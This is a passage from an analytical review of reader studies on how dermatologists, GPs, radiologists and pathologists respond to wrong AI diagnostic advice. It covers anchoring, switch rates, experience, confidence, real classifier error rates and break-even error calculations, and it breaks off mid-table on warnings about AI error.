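Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than 2.1 points, whatever form the advice took, and none of the changes was significant. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations made no detectable difference to the effect of wrong advice. The estimated difference was 2.8 points in the physicians' favour, with an interval from 9.3 points against them to 14.9 points for them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own expertise.

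However, the physicians had very few correct answers to lose. If they started at 11.5% accuracy on the wrong-advice cases, they could lose at most 11.5 points, while lay people with written explanations lost 21.1. Only the human-first participants gave an unaided answer. If half of the 153 physicians were in that group and each saw two wrong-advice cases from the four main diseases, they gave only about 18 correct first answers in total (derived).

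The change of 2.1 points is small but could reflect a considerable switch rate. The published regression results suggest that it was a loss among physicians who saw the prediction alone. Their starting accuracy was 11.5%, so a loss of 2.1 points implies that they abandoned about 18% of their correct answers (derived), close to the 21% minimum for lay people given the same form of advice. With so few answers, this estimate could easily be far off, but the data can't show that physicians were harder to mislead.

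Xu and colleagues recruited the medical students to compare people with different levels of training on the same task. This avoids comparing physicians who name rashes with lay people who classify moles. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0), which is some evidence that training helps people resist wrong advice. But knowing less would also make students more likely to get every wrong-advice case wrong. The preprint shows the students' change in accuracy on those cases only in a chart.

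Neither experiment tested clinicians on the task used in the planted-error studies. The lay people judged pigmented lesions but had no medical training. The physicians mainly judged images of four diseases, three non-cancerous conditions and a lymphoma, none of which is a pigmented lesion. Two of the 12 images each physician saw came from a group of 30 other conditions that included melanoma and nevus. These images were too few to analyse separately, and the main results cover only the four diseases.

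As in the British survey, the wrong advice concerned only a few lesions. The lay people's images came from a pool of 82. If the classifier was wrong on about a sixth of them, all 623 people were responding to the same 14 or so errors (derived).

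## What the experiments show about anchoring and experience

In all three planted-error experiments, clinicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so any anchoring should have made them less likely to switch. If a clinician then dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, that switch shows that the advice overcame the clinician's own judgment, not that the clinician anchored on the AI.

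To show that people anchor on the AI, a study must compare their answers when they see the same wrong advice before making their own diagnosis with their answers when they see it afterward. The comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that lay people anchor on the AI, but it doesn't establish whether physicians do.

Even a clear difference between the AI-first and human-first orders would have two possible explanations. Seeing the AI's answer first may change what people look for in the image, which would harm their diagnoses when the answer is wrong. Or recording a diagnosis first may make people reluctant to change it, which would protect correct answers. An experiment could separate the two by adding a group that studies the image before seeing the advice but doesn't record a diagnosis. If this group resisted wrong advice as often as people who had recorded a diagnosis, reluctance to change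 a recorded answer would explain little of the difference.

### When a shift towards the AI counts as anchoring

Some researchers use "anchoring" more loosely, for any movement towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The participants did this first alone, then again two weeks later with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The researchers interpret the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect.

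But giving weight to an AI's prediction is not necessarily a bias, because the prediction carries information about the tissue. In the classic anchoring experiments by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, the first value was irrelevant to the question, so any pull towards it was an error. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should usually move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice, and 0.44 is slightly less than that.

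The weight may also overstate the AI's influence. Estimates by eye vary, so participants would have given somewhat different answers two weeks later even without the AI. The AI's predictions would still have helped to predict those answers, because both depend on the same tissue. Suppose tumour content varied widely between images, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and each participant's errors in the two rounds were unrelated. The model would then give about equal weight to the first estimate and the AI's prediction, even if everyone had ignored the AI (derived). Real errors tend to repeat, so the distortion is probably smaller, but measuring it would require a group that made both estimates without AI.

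A second measure in the same paper, which the researchers call automation reliance, has a related problem because it ignores the direction of change. It divides the distance a participant's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's prediction. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and ends on 30% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25 (derived). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

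The German skin experiment could support a stricter test of anchoring. Its "malignant" verdicts appeared at a random point between 75 and 85 on the slider, so the exact position held no information about the lesion. If dermatologists who saw the mark at 85 gave higher final ratings than those who saw it at 75 for the same lesion, after adjusting for their first answers, the number itself would have influenced them. Some might have read the higher mark as greater confidence, but an uninformative number would still have changed their medical judgment. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

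### Why clinicians keep their first answers

A clinician who keeps a correct diagnosis against wrong AI advice may have looked again and seen that the advice was wrong, or may just be attached to the first answer. Clinicians with good judgment should keep their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, while those who are merely attached to their answers would keep both about equally often.

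By this test, the German dermatologists' resistance looks mostly like attachment to their own answers. When the AI contradicted them, they kept 86% of their correct answers and 90% of their wrong ones. The British GPs kept 48% and 56%, so they were neither strongly attached to their answers nor good at recognising which ones to keep. In the study by Maron and colleagues, the dermatologists kept 61% of their correct answers and 54% of their wrong ones, a difference that favours correct answers but is well within the margin of error (all derived). The gap is clear only in the large pool of datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, where readers kept 80% of their correct answers and 66% of their wrong ones (both partly derived from the published rates).

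The German dermatologists also kept their first answers too often for their own accuracy. When only the dermatologist or the AI was right, it was the AI in 71% of cases, yet the dermatologists switched in only 11% of these cases (both figures derived). Some of their "wrong" first answers were in the undecided middle of the slider, but being undecided gave them even less reason to ignore an AI they knew to be about 80% accurate.

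The dermatologists may have stuck with their first answers for reasons other than anchoring, however. Nobody had told them how accurate they were, and someone who believes they are right 90% of the time has good reason to overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. People also know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the AI's. And a dermatologist who misjudged a lesion on the first look may well misjudge it again on the second. The low acceptance of correct advice is therefore better evidence that the dermatologists couldn't tell good advice from bad than that they anchored on their first answers.

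### Experience in the skin studies

Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, also had dermatologists answer before seeing advice. The 52 dermatologists rated 25 lesion images and decided whether to cut each lesion out, then saw a computer system's rating and recommendation and could revise their answers. They changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and more experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to change.

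The table compares this study with the later ones. A dash means that the finding on experience is a trend across all participants, with no separate expert group.

| Study | Participants | Measure of experience | Result with wrong advice | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreiseitl and Binder | 52 dermatologists | Experience level | 24% of contradicted answers changed, for right and wrong advice together | – |
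| Vienna | 155 raters, from beginners to experts | Self-reported years of dermoscopy | Median loss of 6.3 points in accuracy | 14 with more than 10 years |
| Maron and colleagues | 12 dermatologists | Board certification, which all 12 had | 39% of correct answers abandoned | All 12 |
| Britain | 50 GPs | Dermatoscope use, among other characteristics | 52% of correct diagnoses abandoned (derived) | 12 with five years or more (derived) |
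| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 37 dermatologists | Experience level | No separate figure for wrong advice | – |
| Germany | 223 dermatologists | Years in dermatology | 14.4% of correct answers abandoned | 161 with more than five years |

Saying that experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice can mean that experts change their answers less often, that they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one less often, or that wrong advice does not affect them at all, and each claim needs different evidence.

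Dreiseitl and Binder found that experts change their answers less often, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same for slider movements. In Vienna, the most experienced raters changed about 15% of their answers and the least experienced 26%. Part of this difference could come from experts being right more often at the start, because the figures include images on which the rater and the classifier already agreed. A more accurate rater agrees with a good classifier more often and so has fewer reasons to change.

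The effect of experience is also small next to the differences between studies. When the AI contradicted them, participants changed their answer in 11% of cases in the German experiment, 24% in Dreiseitl and Binder's, 43% in Maron and colleagues', and 52% in the Vienna comparison of forms of advice. These experiments differed in their tasks, participants and how they displayed the AI's answer. A beginner in one experiment may well have been harder to sway than an expert in another.

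There is much less evidence that experts are less likely to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Testing this requires enough cases at each level of experience in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. To distinguish a switch rate of 10% from one of 20%, a study would need about 200 such cases per group (derived, assuming independent cases and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The 14 most experienced Vienna raters saw about 28 altered images in total. In Britain, the GPs who resisted wrong advice used dermatoscopes more regularly, but the index used to identify them also gave higher scores for diagnostic knowledge.

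The German experiment gives the most direct support, but the effect is tiny. Twenty more years of experience was associated, through trust, with keeping about 2 percentage points more of the correct answers. This estimate excludes any other effect of experience. A direct comparison of switch rates would include both, and the data should be sufficient. Based on the average for the whole sample, the 62 dermatologists with up to five years of experience probably received wrong advice after a correct answer about 160 times in total, and the other 161 about 410 times.

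None of the skin studies supports the claim that experts are immune to wrong AI advice. The Vienna experiment by Tschandl and colleagues included too few experts to settle the question. The study by Maron and colleagues is better evidence against immunity, because its board-certified dermatologists gave up, on average, more than a third of the correct answers that the classifier contradicted.

### Years, skill and confidence

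Years in practice predict diagnostic skill only loosely. HealthDay reports on a comparison of AI models with 652 physicians who diagnosed skin lesions without help. Physicians with less than three years of experience were right 68.2% of the time, and those with more than ten years were right 74.2% of the time. In the German sample, years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. A doctor can spend 20 years in dermatology but see few difficult moles, or rarely learn whether a diagnosis was right.

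Researchers can measure skill directly instead. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which ran on the same website as the Vienna experiment, grouped readers by their scores on their first attempt at three introductory levels. The 11 lowest scorers formed one group, the 9 highest another, and the remaining 21 the middle. A planted-error experiment could group its participants the same way to test whether skilled doctors keep more of their correct answers, whatever their age.

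An expert's confidence varies from lesion to lesion. Raters in Vienna changed their answers less often when they were confident, and the dermatologists in the study by Dreiseitl and Binder were significantly less likely to follow the system when they were sure. If experts resist advice mainly because they are sure more often, experience will give them little protection against wrong advice on the lesions they find hard.

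Rosbach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of experience and confidence by including both in the same model. Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, lowered reliance by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so participants with more than 15 years scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five (derived). Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, lowered reliance by 0.03, but this effect was of borderline statistical significance. More experienced participants seem to rely less on the advice even when they are equally confident.

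This result is tentative because only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, and 15 had more than 15 years. The reliance score also counts changes in any direction. Experienced pathologists may make more consistent estimates from one fortnight to the next, which would lower their score even if the AI influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

In the same model, participants who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the AI may lead people to follow it. The reverse is at least as likely, because people who have just adopted the AI's estimate, or found that it matched their own, have a reason to feel surer. In Maron and colleagues' study, dermatologists' confidence rose whenever the classifier agreed with them, even when both were wrong.

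### How starting accuracy affects the comparison

The choice of measure can make experts look either more or less resistant than they are. People hardly ever move from a wrong answer to the right one after wrong advice. In the German experiment, this happened in 3 of 546 cases. If these recoveries are ignored, two simple formulas describe what wrong advice does in a group:

Loss in accuracy = starting accuracy × switch rate

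Accuracy after wrong advice = starting accuracy × (1 − switch rate)

Resistance to wrong AI advice is best compared by the share of correct answers that readers abandon when the AI contradicts them. In a hypothetical example, beginners are right on 50% of lesions and abandon 40% of those answers, so they lose 20 points and end at 30%. Experts are right on 80% and abandon 25% of those answers, so they also lose 20 points but end at 60%. Experience seems to give no protection if resistance is judged by lost accuracy, and to make readers twice as good if it is judged by final accuracy. The actual difference in resistance is between the 40% and 25% abandonment rates.

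This matters for Vienna, where the published chart shows changes in accuracy by level of experience. If experts and beginners lost the same number of points, the experts would still have kept a larger share of their correct answers. The adjustment is small when the groups differ only in years of experience. With the accuracies that HealthDay reports and a switch rate of 15% in both groups, the less experienced doctors would lose 10.2 points and the more experienced 11.1 (derived). The adjustment becomes important when the groups differ widely in skill, as specialists and generalists do.

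An older study of computer prompts for image readers may be an extreme case. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the prompts raised sensitivity, the share of true cases found, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling diseased from healthy images, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). Among the six best readers, sensitivity fell by 14.5 points. The best readers had more correct detections to lose and less to gain from help, but the size of the fall suggests that high skill does not by itself protect people from a misleading program.

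### Mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology

Three studies in other specialties offer further evidence on experience. In the mammogram and chest X-ray studies, the researchers did not collect unaided answers, so there are no switch rates to compare with those from the skin experiments. In the pathology study, participants gave their own estimates first, as they did in the skin experiments.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists with a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading chest X-rays. The pathology experiment appeared in two papers, the earlier of which is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted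 Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Wrong advice | Order of answering | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted in 12 of 40 mammograms (30%), after 10 with correct advice | Rating made with the AI's help | Accuracy with wrong advice: 19.8% inexperienced, 24.8% moderately experienced, 45.5% very experienced |
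| Gaube and colleagues | Planted in 2 of 8 cases (25%) | Advice shown with the X-ray, before any diagnosis | Wrong on both planted errors: 27.5% of radiologists, 41.7% of other physicians |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Not planted; a real model with large errors on about half the images | Own estimate first, AI-aided estimate two weeks later | Reliance on the AI fell with years of experience |

Accuracy under wrong advice rose most steeply with experience in the mammography experiment. With correct advice, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had only five members and the other two had 11 each.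 Even so, the gap of about 26 percentage points between the most and least experienced groups is more than four times its standard error (derived), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Skill could explain some of the gap, because the radiologists didn't rate the same images without help. The researchers acknowledged that this comparison was missing, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Skill could explain the whole gap only if the very experienced radiologists were 2.3 times as accurate as the inexperienced ones when working alone (derived from the formula for accuracy after wrong advice). A difference that large seems unlikely between qualified readers of the same images, so experience probably helped the very experienced radiologists resist the advice.

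Experience gave only limited protection, though. The very experienced group was right on 82.3% of mammograms when the advice was correct and only 45.5% when it was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to this gap. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their purpose as establishing the system's credibility, and seeing them gave radiologists some reason to trust later advice.

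The difference between experience levels also depended on the direction of the error. When the AI suggested too high a category, meaning a more suspicious finding, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the paper's measure of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. Less experienced readers may have felt less able to dismiss a warning. Dreiseitl and Binder found no such asymmetry among their dermatologists, who followed recommendations to cut a lesion out about as often as recommendations to leave it.

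In the chest X-ray experiment, a smaller share of radiologists than of other physicians got both planted errors wrong. Like the "deferential" label that Xu and colleagues used, this measure depends on how well people read the images as well as how easily advice misleads them, so the difference may not be another case of expertise protecting doctors. Gaube and colleagues also report that 28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the others got both cases right. Together, these figures imply that the radiologists were right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians in about 38% (derived). The radiologists would have the same lead if they were a third more accurate to begin with and just as easy to mislead.

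Radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was 37.5 points higher, so the quality of the advice mattered about as much to both groups. Without unaided answers, nobody can tell how much of each gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice harming.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that susceptibility varies widely between individuals, but two planted errors per person are too few to establish this. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of being misled or mistaken on each case, about 25% would have got both wrong by chance, close to the actual 27.5%. For the other physicians, the expected share is 39%, against an actual 41.7% (both expected shares are derived). Having so few planted errors per person may also explain why none of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience,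 significantly predicted susceptibility. Among the radiologists, more years of experience did go with higher overall accuracy.

All the advice in this experiment came from human experts, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI advice, but the label didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Experts who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues suggest that advice shown before a diagnosis may anchor physicians and lead them to look for confirming signs. Their experiment can't test this, because every participant saw the advice first.

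In the pathology experiment, participants changed 38 correct answers to incorrect ones after seeing wrong AI predictions, and corrected 29 errors after seeing right ones. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 lost answers divided by all 560 AI-aided estimates. A switch rate would be higher because it would divide only by the cases with a correct first answer and a wrong prediction. It could also include some changes unrelated to the AI, since a pathologist's estimate could cross the threshold by chance, moving from 24% to 26% between readings two weeks apart.

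A small study of brain scans comes closest to a fair comparison between levels of experience, because its groups were almost equally accurate without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

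The very experienced readers came closer to being unaffected by wrong advice here than in any of the other experiments. But each group supplied only 30 ratings of these scans, and the nine readers work out to about three per group (derived). Without AI, the most experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of their 30 ratings. Even if they kept all 19, the true switch rate for readers like them could be as high as about 15% (derived, treating the ratings as independent), roughly the rate among the German dermatologists.

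## Planted errors compared with the errors of real classifiers

Planted errors are a good guide to clinical practice only if they resemble the mistakes real classifiers make. The two can differ in how often they occur, which diagnosis they suggest, how confident the advice looks and how difficult the lesion is.

### How often the advice is wrong

Two studies from 2026 tested classifiers on less tidy cases than the usual test images. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison with 652 physicians that HealthDay covered. The team used 1,117 cases, each with patient details, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. They deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer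 Diagnosis*. They tested an older network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks). One version read only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used the photograph and the patient details.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months in which a hospital department in north-west England used DERM, an AI system that assesses urgent skin cancer referrals. The study compared DERM's diagnoses with the pathology results for 318 lesions that dermatologists had seen in clinic and biopsied.

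The table compares these results with the planted errors. Each real classifier's error rate is 100% minus its published accuracy.

| Source of the advice | Options | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors** | | |
| Vienna | 7 | 2 of 17 images (12%), plus natural errors |
| Britain | 7 | 2 of 10 lesions (20%) |
| Germany | 2 | 5 of 24 lesions (21%) |
| **Real classifiers** | | |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 2 | 16.7% |
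| Maron and colleagues | 2 | 18.1% |
| Vienna classifier, public test set | 7 | 19.7% |
| Vienna classifier, patients' own dermoscopic photographs | 7 | 46.1% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 9 | 27.8% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 9 | 33.7% |
| Older network tested by Anriot and colleagues | 9 | 43.3% |
| DERM, biopsied lesions | 7 | 71.4% |

The planted error rates are close to those of real classifiers on clean test images, but well below their error rates on harder or messier images. The Vienna classifier made more than twice as many errors on photographs patients had taken themselves, some of which were blurred or showed kinds of lesion missing from its training images.

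Error rates from tasks with different numbers of options are not comparable. For example, when PanDerm's dermoscopy-only version chose among nine options, it named the wrong diagnosis in 27.8% of cases and did worse than physicians with more than ten years of experience. When it only had to separate benign from malignant lesions, its balanced accuracy was 82%, well above the physicians' average of 65%, and its error rate was 18% (derived).

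Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 studies that assessed patients' lesions as they came into the clinic. Nine asked only whether a lesion was a melanoma, and they see this two-way task as a weakness of the research. In practice, dermatologists have to tell melanoma from many other conditions. Nine of the 11 studies also included only suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions, so even error rates measured in the clinic may not apply to everything a doctor sees. Only one study gave the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with AI, so reader studies remain the main evidence on how doctors react to wrong advice.

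DERM's error rate of 71.4% applies only to a selected group of 318 lesions. The hospital sent every lesion that DERM marked for discharge to a separate human review, so most of the lesions it classified as benign are missing from the count. DERM also does not always report the diagnosis it rates as most likely. Earnshaw and colleagues describe a lesion with a 95% chance of being an ordinary mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, which the system might label melanoma as a precaution. Such a label will usually be wrong, but the designers accept this to miss fewer cancers.

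The dermatologists correctly diagnosed 61.6% of the same lesions, but DERM's diagnosis was already in the patient's record. Nobody knows what they would have said without it, so this study gives no switch rate.

In Vienna, the classifier's own errors probably outnumbered the planted ones. At its average accuracy of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, it would have made about 1.6 errors on the seven images with unaltered output in each batch. If it was right on 54% to 76% of the eight telemedicine images, it made another two to four errors. Raters would then have seen wrong advice on about a third of the 17 images or more (the error counts and this share are derived). Tschandl and colleagues left the poorest telemedicine images out of this test, so an error count near the lower end is more likely.

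### Which wrong diagnosis the advice suggests

If the Vienna study chose at random among the six wrong diagnoses with equal probability, a melanoma with altered output would be labelled "nevus", its closest harmless look-alike, only one time in six (derived).

Real classifiers' errors cluster in particular diagnoses. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* tested a classifier called DEXI, which was right on 83% of nevi, 85% of melanomas and 86% of basal cell carcinomas, but on only 33% of actinic keratoses and 35% of benign keratosis-like lesions. Doctors who used such a program for long enough could learn to distrust it on scaly patches, which they couldn't do if its errors were scattered at random.

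However, natural errors are not always near misses. Earnshaw and colleagues also counted how often DERM at least identified the right family of lesion. Calling a mole a melanoma would count, for example, because both arise from pigment cells. Of DERM's 227 wrong diagnoses, only 73, or 32%, were in the right family (derived). Lesions from different families can still look alike, and DERM's tendency to name the most dangerous possibility would also produce labels from the wrong family.

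Whether an error misses a cancer or raises a false alarm matters more to patients than whether the exact label is right. Among 353 biopsied lesions, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers but correctly classified only 21% of the benign lesions. It therefore missed seven cancers and raised about 162 false alarms, which made up 96% of its errors in distinguishing between cancer and benign lesions (derived). This share is inflated because few of the lesions that DERM classified as benign were biopsied. DERM would have discharged four of the seven missed cancers, which only the human review caught.

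Unlike DERM's errors, PanDerm's leaned towards missed cancers. Its dermoscopy-only version recognised 94% of benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82%, so it must have missed about 30% of malignant lesions (derived), compared with under 5% for DERM. The two sets of lesions are too different to rank the systems, but the contrast shows that natural errors have no typical direction. Their direction depends on where the designers set the threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

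The British survey included one planted false reassurance and one planted false alarm. This balance greatly overstates how often a doctor using a tool like DERM would face false reassurance, but it is more realistic for a tool like PanDerm. An average switch rate over both kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to a particular product. The survey's separate results for the two lesions are more useful, though each is based on a single picture.

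### How confident the wrong advice looks

Across all its diagnoses, the classifier in the study by Maron and colleagues had an average confidence of 34.8% when it was wrong and 71.7% when it was right. The researchers had converted its raw probabilities to a scale from 0% to 100%. With two options, the chosen diagnosis normally has a raw probability of at least 50%. If they rescaled linearly, so that 50% became 0% and 100% stayed the same, the raw averages were about 67% and 86% (derived).

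The German experiment removed this clue by giving right and wrong verdicts the same average probability, about 80%. Its planted errors therefore looked more certain than the natural errors in Maron and colleagues' study. Yet the German dermatologists switched less often, at 14.4% against 39%, so the difference in confidence can't explain that gap and probably narrowed it.

The planted errors in the Vienna study probably gave a high percentage to a diagnosis that was often implausible, so the switch rate there could be higher or lower than it would be for a real classifier's errors.

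Evidence from other classifiers is mixed on whether low confidence reliably signals an error. In *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025), a classifier for ordinary, non-dermoscopic images made most of its errors at low confidence. But its scores for malignant lesions were spread from 0 to 1, while nearly all benign lesions scored close to 0. Some cancers must therefore have scored as low as harmless moles, and a doctor would have had no reason to doubt those scores.

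Raw probabilities can also be too high overall. Developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides a network's internal scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to percentages. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which diagnosis comes first. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a temperature of 2.5 for a skin lesion network. In a two-way task, that correction would turn a displayed 95% into about 76% (derived). A doctor who saw the uncorrected figure would find a wrong answer much more convincing than the network's record justified.

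General-purpose AI models that accept images seem to give the least helpful confidence ratings. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three such models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For the diagnosis they listed first, the average was between 4.1 and 4.2, and it was almost the same whether dermatologists found the case easy or hard. Diagnoses with higher ratings matched those of the dermatologists more often, but the models were overconfident throughout. The German planted errors, whose confidence was steady and uninformative, may therefore resemble these models' mistakes more closely than those of the classifier that Maron and colleagues built.

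### How difficult the lesions are

Küper and colleagues chose their five lesions "without regard to difficulty", but the lesions given wrong advice were harder, as they are with real classifiers. The table gives the share of first answers that were right, and all its figures are derived.

| Study | Where the advice was wrong | Where the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, planted | 46% | 57% |
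| Germany, planted | 51% | 67% |
| Maron and colleagues, natural | 56% | 67% |

A random choice balances difficulty only on average, and with just five lesions a large imbalance can easily occur by chance. Suppose the share of dermatologists who got a lesion right had a standard deviation of 25 points across lesions. The average for five randomly chosen lesions would then typically differ from the average for the other 19 by around 13 points, so a gap of 16 would be unremarkable (derived). Choosing a different five for each dermatologist would have spread the wrong advice over all 24 lesions and almost removed the gap. The researchers could also have grouped the lesions by difficulty and drawn some from each group.

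The German experiment therefore accidentally reproduced one feature of natural errors, with an even wider gap than in Maron and colleagues' study. The Vienna errors probably had the opposite bias, because the experiment altered only correct output, which excluded every lesion hard enough for the classifier to misclassify.

Clinicians are likely to hold a correct answer more firmly when the lesion is easy. If errors are planted on easy lesions, clinicians would therefore tend to give more correct first answers and have a lower switch rate than they would with a real classifier.

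### Harm per case

The switch rate describes what happens after a particular kind of disagreement. To estimate how often wrong advice costs a correct diagnosis across all cases, it has to be combined with the frequency of that disagreement:

Harm per case = AI error rate × share first answered correctly when the AI is wrong × switch rate

For the German experiment, this is 20.8% × 51.0% × 14.4%, or 1.5%, which matches the 82 lost diagnoses in 5,352 cases. For the study by Maron and colleagues, it is 18.1% × 56% × 39%, or about 4%. The next table adds the British survey and the errors that clinicians fixed after correct advice. Its figures are all derived, except the two published switch rates and the planted error rates.

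| | Britain | Germany | Maron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 20% | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| First answer correct when the AI is wrong | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Switch rate | 52% | 14.4% | 39% |
| **Correct diagnoses lost per 100 cases** | **4.8** | **1.5** | **4.0** |
| Errors corrected per 100 cases | 15.4 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| Break-even AI error rate | 41% | 31% | 41% |

The product of the first two factors is almost the same in the two studies of dermatologists. The AI was wrong and the dermatologist initially right in 10.6% of cases in Germany and in about 10% in Maron and colleagues' study. Nearly all of the difference in harm therefore comes from the switch rate rather than from a worse AI or less skilled doctors.

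The formula can also apply a switch rate from an experiment to a more accurate classifier. With an AI error rate of 5% and the other two factors unchanged, doctors would lose 0.4 correct diagnoses per 100 cases to wrong advice at the German switch rate and 1.1 at the rate from Maron and colleagues (both derived). But the other factors would probably change. A very accurate classifier's remaining errors may be on lesions that doctors also misjudge, so doctors would have fewer correct answers to lose. Doctors may also follow a classifier more readily if they rarely see it fail.

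A lost diagnosis in this formula can be anything from a missed melanoma to an unnecessary biopsy. To estimate harm to patients, a hospital would need to do the calculation separately for malignant and benign lesions, using its own AI system's error rate for each. Of these three studies, only the British survey gives enough detail for that.

### The break-even error rate

The break-even error rate is the point above which wrong advice costs more accuracy than right advice adds, as in the earlier estimates for Vienna and Britain:

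Break-even error rate = gain with right advice / (gain with right advice + loss with wrong advice)

The German dermatologists gained 3.1 percentage points with right advice and lost 7.1 with wrong advice. Their break-even rate is 3.1 / (3.1 + 7.1), or about 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 37%, assuming the answers are independent.

The German dermatologists were the hardest to mislead but have the lowest break-even rate, because the rate depends on the ratio of gain to loss, not on the size of either. They lost few correct answers to wrong advice but also gained very little from right advice, so fewer errors are enough to cancel the benefit. The GPs and the dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study followed the AI much more often, whether it was right or wrong, and would still have benefited on balance at an error rate of 40%.

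The two-option classifiers in the first table had error rates of 16.7% and 18.1%, well below 31%. DERM's two-way error rate on biopsied lesions was above 31%, at about 48% (derived). Most of DERM's errors were false alarms, which the calculation weights as heavily as missed cancers, and biopsied lesions are not typical of the lesions it assesses, so this result does not mean that DERM harms patients.

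The calculation also assumes that the dermatologists would treat advice the same way at an error rate of 31% as they did at 21%. They might not, particularly if someone told them about the extra errors. But if they became half as willing to follow any advice, right or wrong, the gain and the loss would both halve and the break-even rate would stay at 31%. The rate would rise only if they became better at rejecting wrong advice while still accepting right advice.

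### Warnings and stated accuracy

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether information about an AI's errors makes people follow fewer of those errors. The participants were students in the first experiment and paid online volunteers in the other two. They sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, as if diagnosing a disease. An AI recommendation appeared with each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on the ten samples that had one particular 60:40 mix of cells, so the simulated AI had a consistent weakness, much as DEXI did with keratoses. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

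The table shows how often they misjudged the mix of cells on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment were derived by averaging two subgroups.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
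| | General warning that AI can be wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI advice at all | 4% | 6% |

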